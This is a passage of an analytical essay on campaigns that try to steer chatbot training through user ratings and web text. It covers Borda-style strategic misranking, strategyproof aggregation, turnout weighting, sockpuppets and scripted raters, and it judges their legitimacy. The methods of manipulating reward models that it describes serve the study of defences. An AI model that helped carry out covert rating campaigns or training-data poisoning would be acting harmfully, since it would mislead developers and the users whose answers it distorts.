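Some experts told the Board that this misunderstands the purpose of the system, which is to find limited areas of agreement, not to settle every dispute. That is a fair defence of Community Notes, because X shows no note when contributors can't agree, but a chatbot has to answer the user somehow. If a developer trained it on bridging scores alone, it would tend to repeat whatever most people on both sides already accept, including a shared indifference to hens, which can't rate the answers. A developer could limit the damage by using bridging only for questions of value and checking facts separately, but moral reformers usually start out as a minority on those questions.

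### The missing histories

Community Notes can estimate a viewpoint only for people who rate often and whose ratings it can link together. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that a contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count. Chatbot users rate much less. In Han and colleagues' study of Meta AI, about one message in a thousand received a heart. A user who reacted at that rate would need to exchange about 10,000 messages to give ten ratings. Anthropic also removes the link to a user's identity before it trains on feedback, so it may be unable to link a user's ratings together.

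Chatbot users also don't usually rate the same text. Notes in Selvam and colleagues' data averaged about 69 ratings each, while most chatbot answers have a single reader. If an advocate and a farmer ask about the same hen, they will probably get differently worded answers, and neither will see the other's.

Li and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem, because a reward model can predict how different people would rate an answer that only one person has seen. The developer would still need some raters with known histories to train the model, and could recruit a panel to rate a shared set of answers. The developer could also choose which answers each member sees, as X does when it requests ratings.

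Developers could collect histories from ordinary users too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a system that shows users two answers from different models, tracks each user's choices over time, and estimates from them how attentive the user is. The system then trains only on the choices of attentive users. This would help remove careless clicks, but members of a good-faith campaign are likely to be among the most attentive raters. To find out whether these raters share a viewpoint, a developer would have to infer its users' beliefs from their histories, and many users would object.

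## Can the rule for combining feedback neutralise a campaign?

Bridging needs rating histories that chatbot developers mostly lack. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, provides many other ways of combining ratings that need less information. Some of these rules stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences, but that helps little against a good-faith campaign whose members rate honestly and gain influence by rating far more often than other people.

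### Preference training as an election

Suppose raters compare many answers to one question, and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to all their choices at once. This amounts to a Borda count, as does LMArena's ranking of models. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that the reward model ranks the answers in the order of their Borda scores.

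Training stops adjusting an answer's reward score when the answer's average predicted chance of winning matches how often it actually wins, which is its Borda score. Against the same rivals, a higher reward score always means a higher predicted chance of winning. The answer with the higher Borda score must therefore also have the higher reward score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model scores all answers with one network, and theorists have shown that simplified models of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The scores also depend on which answers the developer generated, because adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This produces a different election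 method, the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by how many head-to-head contests it wins.

### Ranking a rival last

The Borda count gives an answer a point each time a rater ranks it above another. It has a well-known weakness that a bloc can exploit when there are three or more options. Suppose 100 people compare three answers about the hen that has stopped laying. One suggests soup, another suggests keeping her, and the third, which everybody likes least, suggests killing her and throwing the body away. Sixty people like soup best, and 40 advocates want to keep her.

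| Raters and their ranking | Soup | Keep her | Throw her away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cooks: soup, keep, throw away | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 advocates, honestly: keep, soup, throw away | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| **Total if everyone is honest** | **160** | **140** | **0** |
| 40 advocates, dishonestly: keep, throw away, soup | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| **Total if the advocates are dishonest** | **120** | **140** | **40** |

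The advocates win by claiming that they would rather throw the hen away than eat her, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer soup to keeping her. They sincerely believe in their aim but misstate their preferences in the ratings. This tactic works only if raters see a third answer, because nobody has a reason to lie when comparing only two. The cooks can also retaliate by ranking keeping her last. Soup then wins again with 120 points, but throwing her away comes second with 100.

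An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that people who understand the rule can influence the outcome through their labels and the comparisons they supply. Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, would defeat this particular trick. It trains a model to write answers that hold up in head-to-head comparisons with anything another model might write. Even after the advocates' false votes, soup beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so the model would still suggest soup.

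### The price of a strategyproof rule

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examined two existing methods for learning from people who disagree and found that neither was strategyproof.

One method estimates how much each rater would benefit from each answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. In one of the researchers' examples, two raters judge answers by two features, which could be concern for the hen and useful cooking advice. The first rater values only concern, and the second values only advice. Answer A contains half a unit of each feature, while answer B contains three-quarters of a unit of concern and no advice. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike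 advice as much as she likes concern. A then appears worthless to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

A single liar can do much more damage. In another constructed case for the same method, one rater pretends to have a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The resulting model is worth almost nothing to the group, and the liar gains very little. This is a worst case, and it depends on a method meant to measure how strongly each person feels. A simple count of clicks gives one person much less room to exaggerate.

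Making the method strategyproof can also make the resulting model much less beneficial. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some situations deliver no more than about 1/k of the total benefit that the best possible model would, or about 1 percent with 100 raters.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections. If a voting rule involves no chance, can produce three or more different winners and is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one particular voter. Any election can be rewritten as a training problem, with one answer for each candidate, so a strategyproof training method would be a strategyproof voting rule. The training method must therefore either always follow one fixed rater's preferences or be limited to at most two answers.

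Suppose the method obeys the first rater, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less, while everyone else values B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The method picks A, for a total benefit of about 1, when B would have given about k, the number of raters. A method that can only pick between two answers does no better, because both may be worthless to everybody. Choosing which rater to obey by lottery doesn't help either. If every rater has a different favourite and they all share a second choice that is nearly as good, the lottery picks an answer that pleases only one person.

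### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making further assumptions. Their method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature of an answer. It takes the median, or middle, estimate for each feature, then looks for the model that does best under the least favourable estimates that still fit the data.

Suppose five raters value a mention of the hen's welfare at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the last rater claims a value of 300, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 1.

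The method assumes that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. For example, the model could show more concern for the hen without giving less cooking advice, which isn't always possible in a short reply. If the estimates of raters' preferences were perfect, raters would always do best by reporting their preferences honestly. The estimates always contain some error, so a rater may gain a little by reporting dishonestly. That possible gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

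These results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test them on a language model. Like bridging, the method needs more ratings from each person than most chatbot users give.

Ordinary pooled training may be harder to manipulate than the Borda example suggests. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. They prove that a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons benefits or harms people, on average, as if it settled each question by copying a randomly drawn rater's choice. If raters choose consistently, none of them can gain by lying, because a false choice matters only when the model copies it.

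This result applies to a model that faces the same pairs of answers in use as in training and keeps choosing each answer in proportion to the votes, so it doesn't contradict the Borda example. The advocates' false votes would make such a model waste the hen more often when the alternative was soup. A developer who trains a chatbot hard towards the top-scoring answer loses this protection.

### Honest raters in large numbers

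Strategyproofness deals with what raters report and takes the group of raters as given. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their raters are representative of the population whose preferences the model should follow. A good-faith campaign makes the raters unrepresentative, even though they all report their preferences honestly.

In the earlier example of the hen, 1,000 ordinary ratings favour soup (answer A) over keeping her (answer B) by 600 to 400. A campaign adds 500 honest ratings for B, which then leads by 900 to 600. The median rater's preference switches from A to B, and so does the answer Nash learning favours. A model that copies a random rater suggests keeping the hen 60 percent of the time instead of 40.

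In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to rules that give the winner everything. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, an answer that 50.1 percent of raters prefer can become the only one the model gives, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. Their method is designed to make the model give each answer about as often as raters rank it first. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. Under the strictest version of that limit, a group with 10 percent of the raters could never get the model to give its favourite answer more than 10 percent of the time. The method needs no labels showing who belongs to which group. It infers the possible group sizes from the raters' comparisons, but it can't always recover the exact sizes because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

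This would soften the effect of a campaign, because B would rise from 40 to 60 percent of answers instead of from none to all. But the method counts only the people who rated. The campaigners are a third of the raters, so they get a third of the influence even if they are a far smaller part of the public.

To correct for this, a developer has to know how many people stayed silent. Suppose 100,000 people use the chatbot and 2,000 of them, or 2 percent, are campaigners. If 500 campaigners and 1,000 of the other 98,000 users rate, the turnout bias is the difference between the campaigners' turnout of 25 percent and the others' turnout of about 1 percent. Each campaigner's rating stands for four people, and each ordinary rating stands for 98. Weighted this way, B has the support of 2,000 campaigners and 39,200 others, which is 41.2 percent of users, compared with 60 percent of the unweighted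 ratings.

The weighting nearly removes the campaign's effect. If the weight on ratings equals the penalty for drifting, the odds that the chatbot suggests keeping the hen rise by only about 5 percent, instead of more than doubling. The result depends on how common the campaigners really are.

| Campaigners' share of users | B's share after weighting |
|---|---|
| 2% | 41.2% |
| 10% | 46.0% |
| 16.7% | 50.0% |
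| 33.3% | 60.0% |

When campaigners are a third of all users, the weighting changes nothing, because they are also a third of the raters. The weighting would remove most of a small movement's influence but leave a popular movement's intact.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 ordinary raters resemble the users who didn't rate. They may not, because *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that a satisfied user may not react. If people who like a recipe seldom click anything, even the original 60 to 40 split understates the support for soup.

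Researchers have paid less attention to turnout than to other problems of combining preferences. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues mentions the difficulty of generalising from sampled raters to all users but has no section on turnout or strategic raters. An and Du's February 2026 review lists 18 open problems, including how to design incentives, sampling and the combining rule together so that users and raters can't steer a model towards harmful or partisan behaviour.

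### Weighting, sampling and caps

Weighting requires the developer to know which ratings come from campaigners and what share of users they make up. Conventional survey weights, based on facts such as age or country, are easier to obtain but may not help. If the campaigners are spread evenly across countries, they will dominate the ratings in every country, and weighting by country will leave B at 60 percent. The developer would need to know people's views on animals, or guess them from their chats and ratings.

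A developer can avoid classifying anyone by choosing raters at random. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all compare the two answers, about 20 of them will be campaigners, and B's expected share is again 41.2 percent, with a margin of error of about three points. The developer also decides which questions the raters see, so a campaign can't concentrate on hens. The developer needs a list of users with one entry per person, because someone with five accounts would otherwise be five times as likely to be chosen.

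Random invitations are not enough if most people ignore them. Suppose the developer invites 10,000 users at random and they respond at the same rates as before. About 50 of the 200 invited campaigners will answer, along with about 100 of the other 9,800 people. B's share will be 60 percent, the same as without the invitations. The developer has to raise the response rate among people who don't care much about hens, for instance by paying them.

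A cap on each person's influence helps only when each campaigner submits many ratings. If ten people had supplied all 500 ratings, counting only one from each would reduce B's share from 60 percent to 40.6 percent. A cap can be applied without knowing anyone's opinions, but only if ratings from the same person can be linked. Anthropic's practice of removing the link to users' identities may prevent this.

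| Remedy | B's share with 500 campaigners rating once each | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Nothing about the raters |
| Cap of one rating per person | 60% | Which ratings come from the same person |
| Weighting by country | 60%, if campaigners are evenly spread | Where each rater lives |
| Weighting by campaign membership | 41.2% | Who the campaigners are and how common they are |
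| Random sample in which everyone responds | About 41.2% | A list of users without duplicates |

Another approach, which needs no information about individuals, is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies this approach in votes where many real people abstain and some voters are fake. If the chatbot currently suggests soup, the developer could add 300 imaginary ratings for A, equal to a fifth of the 1,500 real ones. The two answers would then tie at 900, and a tie leaves the current answer in place.

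This also blocks honest change, because with that many imaginary votes B needs more than 60 percent of the real ratings to win, even if no one has organised a campaign. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule better balances stopping fake voters with letting real ones bring about change, unless something is known about who abstains. They get better results when the people who vote are a random sample. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting version has a similar conservative effect, although developers use it for other reasons.

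Removing unreliable raters can strengthen a campaign. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people who answer rating questions have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers excluded highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Campaigners usually have settled opinions, so a consistency test would tend to keep them. If the test removed 300 of the 1,000 ordinary raters at random and none of the campaigners, B's share would rise from 60 to 65 percent.

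None of these remedies makes a click a more reliable sign of a good answer. Nie and colleagues at Meta found that the balance of positive and negative feedback varied widely between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer, even if its raters were perfectly representative.

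### What equal weights leave out

Counting everyone equally ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users prefer soup and would each lose one unit of benefit if the chatbot suggested keeping the hen. The other 40 would each lose three units if it suggested soup. Soup wins the vote, even though users would lose 120 units in total if the chatbot suggested it and only 60 if it suggested keeping the hen. People who bother to rate probably care more than those who don't, so correcting for turnout discards some evidence of strong feeling. But turnout is a poor measure of strong feeling because it also depends on which groups have a mailing list to reach their supporters.

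Developers could measure strength of feeling in other ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison from each person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. The time people take to choose may also help show how strongly they feel.

Weighting all raters equally also leaves out differences in knowledge. A vet's opinion on why a hen has stopped laying should count for more than a random user's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs raters may be doing. If they are applying the developer's own judgement to new cases, the developer can overrule them. If they are supplying evidence, expertise matters. If they are deciding on behalf of the public, they should be a random or representative group. Coyne recommends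 splitting a rating task into separate questions and treating each according to the job it involves. A developer could ask vets whether the hen is ill, and ask a random sample of users how much the hen's interests should count against the cook's.

The most serious objection concerns small groups with a lot at stake. If 1 percent of users are blind, a representative sample of 1,000 people will include about ten blind people, and the other 990 may prefer answers that blind people can't use. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random rater can lose almost all the possible benefit when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference for the opposite. This did not generally happen in the four sets of real choices they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas.

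Researchers have suggested that developers choose the model with the greatest total benefit among those that leave no person, or no group, below a set level. This floor in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor limited that harm, but raising the floor reduced the average benefit.

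This kind of protection gives people a reason to exaggerate. MaxMin-RLHF, the second method that Kleine Buening and colleagues found to be manipulable, picks the answer that is best for whoever benefits least. In their example, the first rater again values only concern for the hen, but the second now values concern and cooking advice equally. Answer A gives each of them 0.5. Answer B gives the first rater 0.75 and the second 0.375, so the method picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike cooking advice, A appears worth nothing to her, and the method picks B to protect her. A developer that protects minorities therefore needs some evidence of harm besides the ratings.

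Another reply is to train several reward models, each for a different part of the population, instead of looking for one answer that suits everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that do this. The chatbot can then show several answers, let users choose a viewpoint, or adapt to each person, so a small group no longer has to outvote a large one to get answers that suit it. But An and Du consider it an open problem how to protect minorities this way without making the separate models easy to manipulate. If a group of hen keepers has only 50 ordinary raters, 500 campaigners who join it will supply about 91% of its ratings.

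Separate models also wouldn't achieve what animal advocates wanted. The advocates would get answers that respect hens, but people who like chicken soup would still get recipes for it. The campaign was meant to change what those other people read, and changing only the advocates' answers makes no difference to hens.

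## What makes an attempt to influence a model legitimate?

Animal advocates want to change the answers that other people get from a model, and most of those people have never heard of the campaign. A developer can reduce the advocates' influence by combining ratings differently, but can't use a formula to decide whether they were entitled to that influence. People who argue about this tend to rely on one of six tests: whether the campaigners are sincere, whether each is a real and separate person, whether they act openly, whether what they submit is true, whether they use the channel for its purpose, or whether they are fair to people who don't take part.

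### Sincerity

A rating is useful to a developer as evidence of what somebody values. If 500 people who care about hens reward an answer that spares one, the developer learns something true about what those people value, whereas the same ratings from 500 pranksters would mislead it. A sincere advocate is also open to argument. If a vet convinced her that a sick old hen would be better off dead, she would rate answers differently, while a hired rater would change his ratings only if his client wanted different ones.

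But people can sincerely support a cause and still cheat to promote it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and Arbel (2021) reported that New York's attorney general had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments from invented supporters of the rules. The student wanted to keep the rules and may have believed in them as firmly as anyone who wrote a genuine comment.

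People can also behave well while arguing for a position they don't hold. A lawyer who names her client at a public hearing and argues the client's case misleads nobody about whose case it is, even if she privately disagrees with it.

### Real and separate people

A count of ratings means little unless the developer knows how many people are behind it. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the attorney general's report on a comment that supported repeal in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Both sides' totals included fakes. Major internet providers paid more than $4 million to lead generators (firms that collect people's details for marketing), which produced 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), there was no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. Fake comments outnumbered real ones by about four to one.

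Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram depend on identity. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* forbids networks of false accounts, pages or groups that the same people run to deceive Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated operations in which false identities are central, and it applies the policy whatever the content or ideology. If five hundred people who care about hens agree to like the same post from their own accounts, they are coordinated but not inauthentic, so they don't break this policy.

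They might have broken an older version of Meta's policy, which forbade people to use accounts, pages or groups to mislead others about how popular something was, even if the accounts were real. Meta later limited this ban to inauthentic accounts, then dropped popularity from the policy, though it still mentions popularity in a separate rule for advertisers.

Requiring people to use their real identities can be unfair. A slaughterhouse worker who writes about hens under an invented name because he is afraid of losing his job misleads readers about who he is but doesn't harm them. Requiring each name to belong to a different person is easier to defend, but 500 people may all be repeating one person's opinion.

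### Real people with machine-written messages

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post messages that software has written for them. An organiser issues an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, and a language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each imitating one participant's background and style. Participants approve the posts and publish them from their own accounts. Software then measures the response, which helps the organiser choose the next instruction. One commercial product, LogiVote, writes unique comments for people to post and has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

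Every account in such a campaign can belong to a real, separate person. The campaign still deceives readers, who think that many people reached the same view independently when a hidden organiser chose it.

Kunst and colleagues also present the case in favour, which animal advocates could easily adapt. Advertisers, influencers and recommendation algorithms already drown out ordinary people, so people who pool their efforts are like workers forming a union. AI can help people express opinions they struggle to put into words. In an authoritarian state, thousands of dissidents who post at the same moment are harder to punish than one who posts first.

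Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for accepting this defence. Poor groups must be able to use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to find out who is behind an instruction, who pays for it and what its purpose is. They must also be able to change the text substantially. Finally, the organiser must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. The researchers conclude that the commercial products fail all four conditions.

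Constance Li's advice to use the thumbs buttons is much more legitimate. It is free to follow, she gave it publicly under her own name, and her listeners chose which answers to rate. The website that writes stories about compassionate AI is harder to judge, because visitors supply only a prompt. If the organisers publish the stories as a machine-written collection, nobody will mistake them for the work of thousands of independent authors. But if visitors posted them on their blogs as their own work, developers would collect one program's output under many people's names.

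### Openness

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. To persuade someone, you offer reasons or incentives that she can weigh for herself. To coerce her, you leave her only one acceptable option, but she still understands why she takes it. A manipulator interferes with her decision without her knowledge, so she acts on someone else's reasons and thinks they are her own.

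People don't need to know every influence on them, because they can rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers who see a health warning on a packet assume that officials put it there to discourage smoking. Susser and colleagues argue that the same warning would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby, hoping that smokers would drink instead, had secretly paid officials to require it.

On this account, influence can be manipulative even when it is well meant and relies on accurate information. In another of their examples, a person loves martinis but worries about gaining weight. Her friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking, which she agrees she shouldn't do. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say her friends have manipulated her, even though she made a better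 decision.

A chatbot in training probably does not make decisions in the sense that matters here, but a campaign could manipulate the developer's staff. They may assume that users rate answers independently, and a group that relies on this assumption while secretly coordinating its ratings exploits their ignorance. Li's audience is in a better position because anyone at the company could watch the discussion.

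A campaign could also manipulate the chatbot's users. A cook who reads that some people keep old hens as pets can weigh that suggestion like any other. She may not know that campaigners helped put it there, but she probably assumes that the company decided how its chatbot talks about animals. If a chicken-feed company had secretly paid for the ratings, she would have the same complaint as the smokers.

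Susser and colleagues add that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it changes someone's decision. They therefore also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. With this term, people can criticise a secret rating drive before anyone can measure its effect.

An attempt to influence a model can sometimes be legitimate without being open. Voters keep their ballots secret, and a user who gives a thumbs-up doesn't owe the company an explanation. Openness also isn't always enough to make an attempt legitimate, since the people behind Poison Fountain announced that they wanted to damage AI models. Some philosophers think manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip still makes her own decision, though perhaps for bad reasons.

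Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing treats openness as only one of several requirements. When editors tell others about a discussion that will settle a dispute, such as whether to delete an article, they must contact a limited number of people, word the message neutrally, not choose recipients for their opinions, and do it openly. By these standards, Li's appeal was open but partisan, since she asked people interested in animals to reward one kind of answer.

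The guideline may also keep out useful people. Willison (2008), in *16th June 2008*, complained that it seemed designed to discourage subject experts in favour of people who know Wikipedia's procedures. Similarly, people who campaign for hens may know more about hens than most people who rate chatbots' answers.

### Truth

If a supermarket has promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens, it is hard to object to a model learning this, because users who ask about the supermarket get a better answer. A rule that campaigners may submit only accurate claims would allow this and exclude the Holocaust denial that some people sent Elon Musk for training Grok.

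Accurate claims can still mislead when someone selects them carefully. Suppose a group adds to Wikipedia every promise about eggs that supermarkets broke, but none that they kept. Each sentence is true, yet readers will think supermarkets are less reliable than they are.

Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, describes a form of wrongful manipulation in which the manipulator influences someone through flawed reasoning, knowing that it works because the other person can't see or correct the flaw. The flaw may be a false premise or a hasty conclusion from true premises. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw the other person would reach a conclusion the manipulator doesn't want.

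This last requirement matters for companies that already share a campaign's aims, as Anthropic does on animal welfare. If a secret group used only its members' honest ratings to push Claude towards concern for animals, Susser and colleagues could still call this manipulation, as in the martini case. It wouldn't meet Christiano's definition unless the group wanted something that Anthropic doesn't. But he offers the definition only as a sufficient condition, so a campaign that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily innocent.

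Much of what campaigners supply is neither true nor false. The story in which Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion deceives nobody who knows it is fiction. A thumbs-up for keeping a hen expresses a preference, which no fact could refute. A rating can still be dishonest, as when someone marks down an answer she likes to punish the company.

### The purpose of the channel

People who invite contributions usually want a particular kind and rely on contributors to provide it. When a US agency proposes a regulation, it normally has to invite comments and consider the relevant points they raise, but it does not hold a vote. A million copies of a form letter raise only the points in that letter, while a single letter with new evidence may require a serious answer. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, treated mass comments as a separate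 matter from computer-generated and falsely attributed ones. People are allowed to organise a letter-writing campaign, but its size carries little formal weight. The fake comments on net neutrality therefore couldn't outvote anyone, but they could give a false impression of public opinion and make genuine comments harder to find.

Thumbs buttons work more like a poll, in which the number of responses matters. The company is asking users whether an answer was good. An animal advocate who marks down a chicken soup recipe because it ignores the hen's interests is answering that question by her own standards. A #Keep4o supporter who marked down a good answer from GPT-5 would be protesting the loss of GPT-4o instead of rating the answer.

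However, the owner of a channel decides what it is for, and may choose a purpose that makes criticism difficult. If a company gives users no effective way to object to a decision, a user who misuses the thumbs button in protest has a reasonable excuse, though she still gives the reward model false information about the answer.

The open web has no single purpose. A campaigner can publish an essay on her own site for any reason she likes, including to influence a future model. But if she posts the same argument in the comments on a thousand recipes, she uses other people's pages for something neither the owners nor the readers asked for.

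### Fairness to people who don't take part

Most users don't rate answers or write for training sets, but a successful campaign can change the answers they get. Christiano defends a principle of political equality, under which people should have equal shares of effective power over the society they live in. He accepts an inequality only if it gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. He includes "informational power", the ability to understand politics and to spread information about it. Most people don't have time to learn much about politics, so they depend on others who know more, as patients depend on doctors.

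In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) replies to critics of his book on social hierarchy, one of whom had pointed to the languages, customs and values that shape everyone in a society. Kolodny answers that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence these shared frameworks, they have greater power over those others, who can object that this makes them inferiors. One natural remedy is equal influence.

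Neither philosopher was writing about how companies train chatbots. The comparison is weaker because a user can switch chatbots more easily than a citizen can change governments. But hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, so changing one could plausibly affect a society's shared values. Kolodny also points out that a decision can be correct without being democratic. Being right about hens wouldn't entitle the advocates to more influence than other people.

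Campaigners might reply that everyone has an equal opportunity for influence because anyone with an account can press the same buttons. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, calls equal opportunity for influence the orthodox ideal among political egalitarians. He says he used to accept it, but came to doubt it because of how Australia treated its First Nations citizens between 1962 and 1983. They could choose whether to enrol to vote, while other citizens had to enrol. Both groups had the opportunity to vote, but the law ensured high turnout only among other Australians. Similarly, a thumbs button that everyone can press gives little influence to people who don't know what it does or haven't been reminded to use it.

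Strictly equal influence is too demanding, though. Suppose the blind users in the earlier example, who make up 1 percent of all users, organise until they provide 10 percent of the ratings on picture descriptions. It seems right that they should have more say about answers they depend on. Christiano's exception might cover them, since other users would otherwise outvote them. Animal advocates can't use the exception in the same way, because a successful campaign gives power to the advocates and not to the hens, though it may get the hens better treatment.

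### The argument from existing bias

The advocates' best defence is that the process they are trying to influence was never fair or neutral. In full, the argument runs:

1. The text and ratings that models learn from already favour some views over others.
2. Developers already choose their models' values, so a model that campaigners leave alone isn't neutral.
3. The existing data and choices neglect something important, such as the interests of hens.
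4. Adding the neglected view makes the model less biased.
5. Campaigners are therefore entitled to add it.

Training data favours some views, as Waight and colleagues' work on state media shows, but an imbalance isn't always a bias. The web may have more recipes for chicken soup than essays on the interests of hens simply because more people want to make soup. To call this a bias, the advocates need a standard to compare it with, such as what the public would think after careful reflection, or what is morally right.

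Developers choose values for models too, which is a good reason for the public to want some control over those choices. But that doesn't entitle whichever group organises first to share the developers' power. A developer is also easier to hold responsible than a campaign, because everyone knows which company made the model.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that hens' interests matter and that models neglect them. This moral claim may well be correct, but many people reject it, and counting recipes or ratings cannot establish it.

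Even people who accept it may disagree about how much correction a model needs. In the earlier example, ordinary ratings favour soup by 600 to 400, so 200 extra ratings for keeping the hen would make the balance even. The campaign adds 500, which makes the ratings 900 to 600 in favour of keeping the hen, the same ratio as before but in the other direction.

Another objection is that any group can use this argument. Musk could use it to defend his request for "politically incorrect" facts, and South Korean and Japanese campaigners could each say that a chatbot's answer about Dokdo reflects the other country's bias. The argument justifies all of them unless some groups are right about what models neglect and others are wrong. The groups disagree about which of them are right, so the argument won't convince anyone who doesn't already share the campaign's values.

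Groups differ greatly in money and numbers, and some interests have no group behind them. An advocate could still say that every group should be free to campaign, since their biases might then partly cancel out. Kunst and colleagues, however, expect rival political factions to copy one another's methods until success depends on who has the better coordination software.

Users also never agreed to have a campaign change the answers they get. The cook who wanted a soup recipe had no say in whether her chatbot should mention keeping the hen. Advocates can correctly answer that she didn't agree to the existing training data or the developer's choices either, but this shows only that the present arrangement also lacks her consent. They may consider the hens' lack of consent more serious. Requiring every user's agreement would make it impossible to give a chatbot any values, so it can't be the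 right standard. A more reasonable standard is that users can find out who is trying to influence the chatbot and have a real chance to object.

Saying that a campaign corrects a bias can also hide a conflict of interest. Christiano considers activists' persuasion fully legitimate if they acknowledge both the aims they may share with their audience and the ways their interests may conflict, and manipulative if they don't acknowledge the possible conflict. A poultry farmer may lose customers if chatbots encourage people to keep hens or stop eating chicken. Advocates who tell a developer that they are only making its model more balanced don't mention that possible loss.

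### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five hypothetical campaigns, all by people who sincerely care about animals:

- **Advocates' thumbs:** 500 people follow public advice like Li's and honestly rate answers from their own accounts.
- **Scripted ratings:** 500 real people follow a private script that tells them what to ask and how to rate the answers, whatever they think of them.
- **Wikipedia edits:** a few volunteers add accurate, sourced facts about animal welfare to relevant articles.
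- **Machine-written stories:** a small group posts thousands of stories on the open web to influence training, and labels them as the work of a language model.
- **Sockpuppets:** one person secretly rates answers from 500 accounts.

| Test | Advocates' thumbs | Scripted ratings | Wikipedia edits | Machine-written stories | Sockpuppets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
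| Real, separate people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few people behind many texts | No |
| Open | Advice is public, clicks are unlabelled | No | Yes, if they declare their shared aim | Yes | No |
| True or honest | Yes | Not when the script overrides a rater's opinion | Yes, if the selection is fair | Fiction, honestly labelled | Opinion may be honest, number of people is false |
| Fits the channel | Yes | No | Yes, if the facts belong in the article | Unclear | No |
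| Fair to others | Doubtful | Doubtful | Mostly, since others can change the edits | Doubtful | No |

Sincerity doesn't distinguish these cases, though campaigners often mention it first. The scripted ratings differ from the sockpuppets' ratings in coming from real identities, but both misrepresent what 500 people think, because the sockpuppets' owner invents the people and the script's author replaces their opinions. Under Meta's policy, only the sockpuppets' owner would be at fault. Wikipedia's guideline is stricter about recruitment and would also count against the private script.

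The machine-written stories are open but may be unfair. The group labels them, so it deceives nobody, and a developer can leave them out. But if the developer's filters miss the labels, a handful of people will have supplied as much text as thousands of ordinary writers. The Wikipedia volunteers are also few, and a developer may give their edits extra weight. They have a better claim to fairness because other editors can check, balance or delete what they add before a model trains on it.

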